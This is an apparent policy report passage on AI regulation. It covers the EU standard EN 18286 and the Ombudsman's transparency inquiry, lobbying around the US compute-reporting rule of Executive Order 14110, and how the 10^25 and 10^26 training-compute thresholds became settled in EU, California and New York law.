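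The obvious test for capture is to compare the enquiry draft with the published standard and see whether the changes favoured industry. The descriptions of scope differ in one respect. The December newsletter described the draft as covering the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, but the list in CEN's published abstract leaves out "improvement". A company might welcome that change, since maintaining a system costs less than continually improving it.

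The missing word does not show that industry gained, and it is weak evidence about the rest of the text. A scope statement describes what a document is about and usually imposes no duties, so later clauses could still require improving the system. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a guide to the British edition, still lists improving the system among the things the standard covers. The editors may also have cut the word for consistency or to bring the scope closer to the Act.

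ANEC's reaction is slightly more informative. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body says that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and it describes the standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC would have had little reason to praise a text that companies had badly weakened after the enquiry. But it helped to write the standard, so it has an interest in presenting it as a success.

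A proper test would compare the enquiry draft with the cited standard clause by clause and trace each change to a comment. The comparison is feasible because the draft was open to the public during the enquiry and the public now has a right to see the cited standard. Tracing the changes is harder without the committee's confidential working documents.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, and asked for the affiliation of every expert, a declaration from consultants of which clients they represent, public minutes and working documents, and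 a better balance of interests.

Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards would involve broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The Court of Justice had said in *James Elliott Construction* that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

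In its reply of February 2026, the Commission partly conceded this point. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but insisted that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. It was much less willing to concede on openness. It argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright and sell the finished standards.

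The complainant had also proposed that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on legislation and policy. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this rule would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems, and JTC 21 would lose expertise it badly needs.

This is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but the complaint asked mainly for disclosure. A Google engineer could keep drafting clauses after disclosing her employer. A consultant could do the same after naming the client who pays for his time, though some clients might then prefer not to send one. The Commission said only that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need study. Publishing every draft for free might reduce sales, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of employers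 would.

In a second letter in April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but wrote that important issues remained. She pointed out that the Court had never decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

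In November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies make their work on AI more transparent. By addressing the request to the Commission, she at least partly rejected the Commission's argument that the bodies' rules are an internal matter. The Ombudsman cannot enforce the request, so the outcome depends on whether the Commission agrees.

### Proposed remedies

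The most drastic remedy is for the Commission to take over from the committee and write common specifications itself. Officials would then be publicly accountable for every clause. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it preferred to support JTC 21 and, if necessary, to fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider only if finished standards proved inadequate. Officials writing common specifications would also still need industry's knowledge. If a shortage of experts is causing the delays, they would have to consult many of the people who already sit on JTC 21, possibly in meetings that are no more open.

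Other proposals would keep the committee and change who can take part. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for more funding and simpler access for small firms, unions and civil society, clearer governance of technical committees, and easier public access to standards. The French standards body is using EU money to prepare training materials for new members of JTC 21, which could help people who lack long experience of the procedures. Money and training would let a charity stay until the end of a long project, but would not give it a vote. Showing that seven speakers work for the same company would require disclosure of employers and clients, which is probably the cheapest reform available.

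The Commission's reform proposal of October 2026 aims for both wider participation and faster work. These aims can conflict, because an organisation with one part-time expert needs time to read a draft and consult its members. When CEN and CENELEC had to choose between wider drafting and a faster result in October 2025, they chose the faster result, with the Commission's support.

EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the Commission's first request to citation. That is already faster than the four-year average the proposal aims for, but the standard still arrived well after its original deadline. For AI, the target would therefore change little, and the proposal's value depends mostly on how strict its new transparency duties are and whether Parliament and the member states keep them.

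## The American compute-reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

American officials wrote their compute-reporting rule themselves and published a draft for comment, so outsiders can see much more of how it was written than they can for a JTC 21 standard. They can see least about the months before October 2023, when the White House was deciding what to require. Politicians and reporters have since argued about who helped write those requirements and whether a foundation with ties to AI companies had too much influence on them.

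### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report:

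- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer

The order required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked its model for biological risks had nothing to report about them. It also gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release.

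Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The Commerce Department had to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to require reporting, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, provisional thresholds applied. A model had to be reported if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster had to be reported if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second, was in a single data centre and had a network faster than 100 gigabits a second.

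Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require reports from companies for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support national defence. BIS already used this power to survey defence suppliers. By relying on the act, the White House avoided having to ask Congress for a new law, but BIS had to justify reports on AI safety as information about the defence industry.

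BIS made that case in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed a permanent rule that September. It argued that makers of military equipment would need to build these models into their products, so officials had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also said the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The second argument covers most of the dangers described in the order, but it relies on a broad definition of a study of industry.

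Before any reporting rule existed, BIS sent a one-time mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

### What BIS proposed

The proposed rule would have replaced the single survey with quarterly notices, each covering plans for the next six months. A developer planning in April 2025 to begin a very large training run in September, for example, would have had to email BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order. The developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

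The rule applied to any training run above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. This made the reporting requirement easier to enforce, because a company could not avoid it by arguing that its model was harmless. It also made the method of counting operations more important.

BIS settled only part of that method. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, in line with industry convention. Its definition of training included fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. But BIS did not say whether to add successive rounds together. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The developer would have to file a notice if these counted as one run, totaling 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if they counted as two.

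BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some clusters, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have included others. It planned a separate survey for models trained on biological data.

The thresholds for clusters and training runs fit together. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in

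10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

If the cluster sustained 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, a figure assumed for illustration, the run would take about 29 days. A cluster of this size would need about 320,000 A100 processors.

A cluster half that size would take about 58 days at the same rate of use. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but an American developer using it would still have to report the run. The cluster reports would therefore have been most useful for showing the government where somebody could train a very large model quickly, even if nobody had announced plans to.

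BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms. It also noted that 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for all or virtually all of the models then in use, so under the rule the government would at first have learned mainly about future models.

### Alstott's proposals and section 4.2

The best public evidence of outside influence on section 4.2 comes from Jeff Alstott's testimony at a Senate hearing six weeks before Biden signed the order. Alstott was a senior scientist at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has advised the American government for decades, and had previously worked on technology policy in the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six proposals, two of them about screening synthetic genetic material. The table compares the other four with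 section 4.2, with the first split into its two parts.

| Alstott's proposal | Section 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters that could train powerful models, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Owners report clusters, but the threshold is much higher |
| Cluster owners secure them and check who is running very large computations | Commerce proposes rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies |
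| Developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure | Developers above 10^26 operations report what security they have |
| Independent assessors examine frontier models, and unsafe ones may be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such provision |

The shared figure of 10^26 does not show that Alstott chose it. White House staff may already have settled on the number, and he could have heard it from former colleagues. The cluster thresholds differ considerably. Ten thousand A100 processors perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of the order's threshold, and the same number of chips three times as fast would still reach less than a tenth of it.

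Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND in September 2024 to demand an account of its role. He claimed in the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, which is an overstatement. Section 4.2 addressed several of the same subjects but mostly required companies to report what they were doing, whereas Alstott wanted them to meet a standard. The section did not include his most demanding proposal, an independent assessment that could delay a model's release.

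The letter also relies on a December 2023 Politico report. As Cruz summarises it, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz does not say who told Politico about the drafts. He writes that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped to draft the order. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson has also said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order.

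RAND's involvement is therefore undisputed, but accounts of its extent differ. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre that had just published a report on protecting model weights, said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that neither he nor his centre had worked on the order or known about it in advance. He added that AI companies had already agreed to its provisions on securing weights in voluntary commitments to the White House months earlier. If so, the companies helped shape that part of section 4.2 through those earlier commitments.

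Dated copies of RAND's drafts would show how much of the order's wording came from RAND. They might also show what officials rejected, which the final order can't.

### The foundation, the fellows and Anthropic

The controversy extended beyond RAND because Open Philanthropy was funding its work. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put much effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. In spring 2023 the foundation gave RAND $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

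Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, in September 2023.

Politico also reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government. Open Philanthropy had helped set it up with nearly $3 million. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators who were leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

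The article also describes a document more directly related to compute policy, a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI that Alstott emailed in April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final.

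The people and organisations in the article rejected the idea that donors' financial interests had shaped the advice:

- Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called it misguided to suggest that the foundation or its grantees acted for financial gain. He argued that rules on frontier models would impose costs on rich companies such as Anthropic and spare smaller ones.
- Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risks or direct them to particular congressional offices.
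- RAND said that its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts of interest.
- Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

Politico published the article two weeks before Biden signed the order. It shows that people with Open Philanthropy funding had good access to Congress and some departments, but it doesn't identify any Horizon fellow as a drafter of section 4.2.

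The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of how Ben Buchanan joined the White House (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Matheny, who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Buchanan, a senior member of CSET's staff, under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month.

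Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding at the time, but because of the reimbursements, the government ultimately paid Buchanan's salary. The records show that Matheny brought a former colleague into government to work on AI policy, but not who wrote the reporting duty. The Washington Examiner connects Buchanan mainly with limits on chip exports, which Anthropic later supported, and acknowledges that his ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated his views. Buchanan said that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

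### What the commenters wanted

BIS gave the public 30 days, until 11 October 2024, to comment on its proposal. Four of the responses show how interested groups' views of it differed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented on behalf of American business in general in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) commented on behalf of technology companies. The other two responses came from think tanks. Omaar presented the Center for Data Innovation's view in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) summarised its requests in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

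| Request | Made by | What BIS had already proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports once a year, or at most twice | Chamber (once), CCIA (once or twice) | Quarterly notices, with an invitation to suggest alternatives |
| 60 days to answer questions | CCIA | 30 days |
| Confidential treatment | Chamber, CCIA | Already included, but without an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests |
| No repeated reports on an unchanged model or cluster | CCIA; the Chamber asked for clarification | A simple notice of no change, though the wording of the rule left doubts |
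| A consistent method of counting compute | CCIA | One rule on counting operations |
| Less reliance on compute thresholds | Center for Data Innovation | The order's 10^26 threshold, with updates to come |
| A voluntary way for companies' staff and third parties to report | IAPS | Nothing |
| Extra reports between quarters after a sudden advance | IAPS | Follow-up questions, but no extra reports |
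| Sharing of safety information with other bodies | IAPS | Strict limits on disclosure |

The two trade associations objected mainly to the work involved in reporting. They did not ask BIS to abandon the reporting duty or raise the 10^26 threshold. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and both associations divided this by 15 companies to get 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected for each company, but it is the minimum, since covering only ten companies would have raised the average to 500 hours.

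Both associations said the estimate was too low, and they may well have been right, since a single report could involve engineers, security staff, testers and lawyers. But neither gave its own figure, so BIS had no way to check the claim or judge how much time annual reports would save. Even 1,000 hours would be a small burden for a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Annual reports would also have weakened the rule by letting companies train and release large models before telling BIS, a problem that neither association discussed. A company that reported only each January, on its plans for the next six months, could decide in July to train a model, release it in November and not report it until the following January. BIS could have compromised by requiring a short notice before each run and a full report once a year.

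Omaar raised more fundamental objections, warning that compute thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. The first objection is serious, but the order gave BIS room to respond because it called for "technical conditions" without requiring that these always be amounts of compute. The burden on open-source projects would probably have been small at first, since few volunteers or university laboratories could afford 10^26 operations. A large company that releases its models openly would still have had to report.

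IAPS wanted BIS to receive information not only from company representatives but also from other people. An engineer who thought an employer had left a worrying test result out of a report could then have told BIS directly. This would have addressed the biggest weakness of a reporting rule, which is that the company decides what to include. But IAPS also wanted BIS to share safety information with other bodies, while the trade associations wanted tighter confidentiality. BIS probably could not have satisfied both without new legal advice, because the Defense Production Act forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

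The commenters also disagreed about who should help work out the details. The proposed rule listed broad topics but left the questions to instructions that BIS would send to each company. CCIA wanted an open consultation on the standard questionnaire, but also asked BIS to refine the process in close consultation with industry, especially the companies likely to report. It recommended drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's principles for measuring compute. IAPS proposed a process that would include other groups too. If BIS had mostly consulted the companies, they could have influenced the questions they were asked, and much of that influence would not have appeared in the public docket.

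### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about three months after comments closed. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it ever formally withdrew the proposal. Either way, a proposed rule is not binding, so no company ever had to send a quarterly notice.

The rule relied on BIS's authority to survey industry under the Defense Production Act. That authority came from Congress, so it outlasted Biden's order. The president's instruction to use it for regular reports on large models ended with the order. A later administration could give a similar instruction without new legislation, though a court might look closely at whether safety reports are really a study of the defence industry.

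The revocation also removed the best chance to measure industry's influence. A final rule would have shown whether BIS had moved from quarterly to annual reports, as the trade associations asked, and whether it had added a reporting route for employees. Without one, researchers have only the comments, which show what each group wanted but not which requests BIS would have accepted.

### Was it capture?

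Wei and colleagues' two-part test requires a definition of the public interest. A reasonable definition is that the government should learn about the largest training runs early, without burdening people who train smaller models. The proposal served that interest fairly well. Its main gaps were that it required no tests and relied on companies to describe their own results truthfully. Companies may have preferred these gaps, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded the White House to leave out stronger requirements.

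Industry's influence is also harder to establish than Cruz suggests in his letter. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Cruz calls it the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity. That is a good reason to disclose the connection, but a critic who treats the foundation's influence as Anthropic's would have to show that the company or its investors used the foundation to obtain a rule that helped them.

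Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted the reporting duty for commercial reasons. A start-up training models below 10^26 operations would not have had to report to BIS, so the rule would not have protected large developers from new competitors. Licensing would have served that purpose much better. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the leading companies. Alstott had proposed licences in April 2023, but section 4.2 did not include them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed them in June 2023.

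Carpenter and Moss also define capture as the work of the regulated industry. This case fits better under a wider definition, in which another organised interest can do the capturing. A network of experts with shared beliefs and a wealthy funder had access to the people writing the order, and some of what it wanted ended up in the text. Even then, it would be capture only if the public lost by it. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that attention to future catastrophes would crowd out work on bias, misinformation and privacy. That would harm the public, but to show that the order caused it, they would need an example such as a rule on biased hiring software that officials dropped or delayed because they were busy with compute reports.

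The network also looks more closed than the group of people who argued in writing for compute thresholds. Matheny, Buchanan and Alstott knew one another's work and moved between a few institutions that shared a funder. Officials needed what they had, especially technical expertise, and had the authority to turn their ideas into policy. Alstott asked for his licensing proposal to be kept off the internet, which made the proposal harder for outsiders to criticise.

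But the network did not control access to the White House. Venkatasubramanian, a prominent critic, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. BIS then invited comments from anyone. Officials may have relied on the network largely because they had few experts of their own, the same reason Zwetsloot gave for needing fellowships.

The network also could not save the reporting duty when the government changed, although the 10^26 figure survived in state laws. The Trump administration later returned to some federal oversight of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), but by then other people had influence with the president. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, says that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly helped persuade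 Trump to drop a planned order on frontier models in May 2026, and that he later issued a softer one.

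## How a provisional threshold becomes settled

Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 operations only as a provisional threshold, but California and New York wrote the same number into law after the order was revoked. The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25 through a round of amendments to the AI Act, even though outside experts recommended raising it.

Both numbers show signs of stabilisation, in which people come to treat a contested technical choice as settled and copy it without further debate. This can be harmless, since no legislature has time to reopen every number in every law. But if habit keeps a figure in place, evidence that it is wrong may not be enough to change it, and whoever suggested it first has had a lasting influence that few people examined.

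### Why technical arguments end

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how arguments about a technology end, using the bicycle as their main example. The air tyre was first introduced as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until bicycles with air tyres began to win races. The argument ended because the tyre turned out to solve a different problem, how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker also described rhetorical closure, in which people become convinced that a problem has gone away whether or not it has. For example, an advertisement for one Victorian bicycle promised "almost absolute safety".

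Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, examines who believes technical figures. The engineers who estimated a missile's accuracy knew how much judgement had gone into the estimates. Opponents of the missiles doubted the estimates too. Doubt was lowest among people between these two groups, who were committed to the missiles but not involved in the measurements. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

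Economists have a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be convinced. Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard lasted because typists had learned it, so employers bought it, so new typists learned it as well. (Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that rival keyboards were any better.) W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of such lock-in can be put simply. Suppose option A is worth a to a new adopter and option B is worth b, and each earlier adopter of an option makes it more valuable by r. The new adopter chooses A if

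a + r × n_A > b + r × n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. Imagine a state senator who thinks that a threshold of 3 × 10^26 would suit her state better than 10^26, by two points on some scale. Each existing law with the same number is worth one point to her, because companies already count to it and lawyers have already interpreted it. If three laws use 10^26 and none uses her preferred figure, she copies 10^26. Her law then makes it harder for the next senator to do anything else.

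A compute threshold could become settled through evidence, if tests showed that models become dangerous at about that scale. It could become settled through authority, as a speed limit does, because a legislature has chosen a number and companies must obey it. Or it could become settled because changing it seemed more trouble than it was worth. The clearest way to tell these apart is to see what changes the number. New measurements should change a threshold based on evidence, while one based on authority should last only as long as the law behind it.

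### Two numbers and their first reasons

Neither number was initially settled by evidence. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) pointed out that none of the policies explained why they used 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a higher or lower number. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold, and the European one would affect only a handful. She called both precautionary because they rested on a belief about future models.

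It is not clear whether Jeff Alstott, White House officials or someone else first proposed 10^26. Within a year of the executive order, Belfield wrote that the figure "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". He added that governments intended it to rise over time so that it would affect only a few frontier systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration used the figure again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that the Trump administration abandoned a few months later.

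The European threshold has a more visible origin. According to CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, the AI Act originally regulated AI systems by their use. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, using training compute to identify those that posed systemic risk. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

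A threshold of 10^25 fitted this definition in 2023. Belfield puts GPT-4, then the leading model, at 2 × 10^25 operations. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise think that legislators probably chose the figure to catch the most advanced models of the time. The figure therefore reflected which models led the field in 2023, not what those models could do.

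### How the European figure entered routine use

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, explains that the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects its capabilities. If it rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions, so a failed challenge doesn't delay the classification.

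The guidelines also set their own thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model above that threshold does not count if it can do only a narrow job, such as transcription or weather forecasting. The AI Office proposed a limit of one third of 10^25 operations for companies that modify someone else's model, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. A company that exceeded it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The office knew of no modification that large and described the limit as "forward-looking".

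Each new rule that refers to the main threshold of 10^25 makes that threshold slightly harder to change. The limit for modifications, for example, is a third of 10^25, which only makes sense if 10^25 is right. If the Commission raised the main threshold to 10^26, it would have to decide whether to raise the limit for modifications tenfold too.

Developers have meanwhile started using the threshold in their paperwork. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, adds up the compute from each stage of training and gets 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the largest model. It concludes that the stricter duties do not apply because this total is far below 10^25. The report did not need to go further, since a developer preparing a model for release has no reason to ask whether 10^25 is a good measure of danger. This resembles the pattern MacKenzie described. Researchers who study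 compute thresholds attach many caveats to them, but the people who apply them need only know which side of the line a model is on.

### How the American figure entered state law

California's first attempt to use the 10^26 threshold failed. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have let a state agency change the compute figure starting in 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

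A year later Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold. The new law was much milder, mainly requiring developers to publish what they do about safety and report serious incidents. It dropped the $100 million test and reserved its most extensive requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The proposed federal rule had left open whether to count compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and SB 53 adds it to the compute of the original training run.

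New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million test for the cost of compute. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

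| Text | Value | Added conditions | Duty triggered | Who may change the value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose model; provider may rebut | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission, by delegated act | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
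| Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Generates language, images or video; not limited to a narrow task | Basic duties for general-purpose models | Commission | In use |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan and safeguards | State agency from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26, including later training | Fullest duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | In force since January 2026 |
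| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Main duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |

In both states, the financial test changed from one version to the next, but the threshold number of operations stayed the same. That number had become settled. Politicians still disagreed about which companies the law should burden, but they argued about spending and revenue.

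The revenue test also has some of the effect that raising the compute threshold would have had. As training gets cheaper, more small companies will pass 10^26, but they will be exempt from the heaviest duties because their revenue is low. The exemption doesn't depend on what their models can do, so a start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model would have lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one.

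### How well compute tracks danger

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. Hooker thinks it is too unreliable even for that. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, on a public leaderboard. Better data and training methods had made up for its smaller size.

The comparison between Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B overstates the problem with compute thresholds because it uses model size rather than training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Multiplying six by parameters and tokens gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama-3 8B therefore had 4 per cent of Falcon's parameters but 19 per cent of its training compute. That it still performed better is a problem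 for using any single number to represent capability, and Hooker is right that the relationship between compute and capability changes quickly. But neither model came near 10^25 operations, so the example provides little evidence about the most capable models, for which the thresholds were meant.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall with more compute, but they have a poor record of forecasting which abilities will appear. A legislator who wants to catch models that can help build a biological weapon therefore can't derive a compute threshold from scaling laws. Hooker adds that known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already occur far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects what the thresholds are for, and that most AI rules should not depend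 on compute at all.

Hooker also warned that the laws did not define the count well enough to prevent manipulation. Erben and colleagues have since tried to close this gap. They describe two methods, one based on the number of parameters and tokens and one on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. When some of the inputs are guesses, the two methods can differ by a factor of two. *Thomson* estimates chip utilisation separately for each stage, and its total is about 2.2 times what it would have been if it had assumed 30 per cent throughout. Both totals are so far below the 10^25 threshold that the difference does not matter. But with the same ratio, a developer whose lower estimate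 was 6 × 10^24 would have a higher estimate of 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Some counting rules leave larger gaps. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest single contribution, 10^25, rather than the total, 10^26. They admit that someone could use this rule to hide compute, but they have seen no sign of it and prefer a rule that is easy to apply.

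### Capability that comes after the main training run

A more serious difficulty, raised in work from 2025 and 2026, is that developers can now improve a model in several ways without a larger initial training run.

Fine-tuning attracted attention first. Heim and Koessler estimated that it takes about 1 per cent of compute, a figure that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still supports, but they knew of one language model for which the share was about 14 per cent. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier. A law can deal with this change by counting later training, as California's does.

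Distillation is harder to handle. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a large model, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10^24. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability. If regulators count only the second run, the small model falls below every threshold for dangerous models. If they count both, a university that trained a modest model on a public chatbot's answers might be held responsible for computation it never performed and can't measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distilled models can also run on private hardware, where people may use them without anyone else knowing how.

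The most fundamental challenge is inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 training operations if the model answered in one pass might need only 10^24 if it used these methods. Neither the European threshold nor the American order took inference into account.

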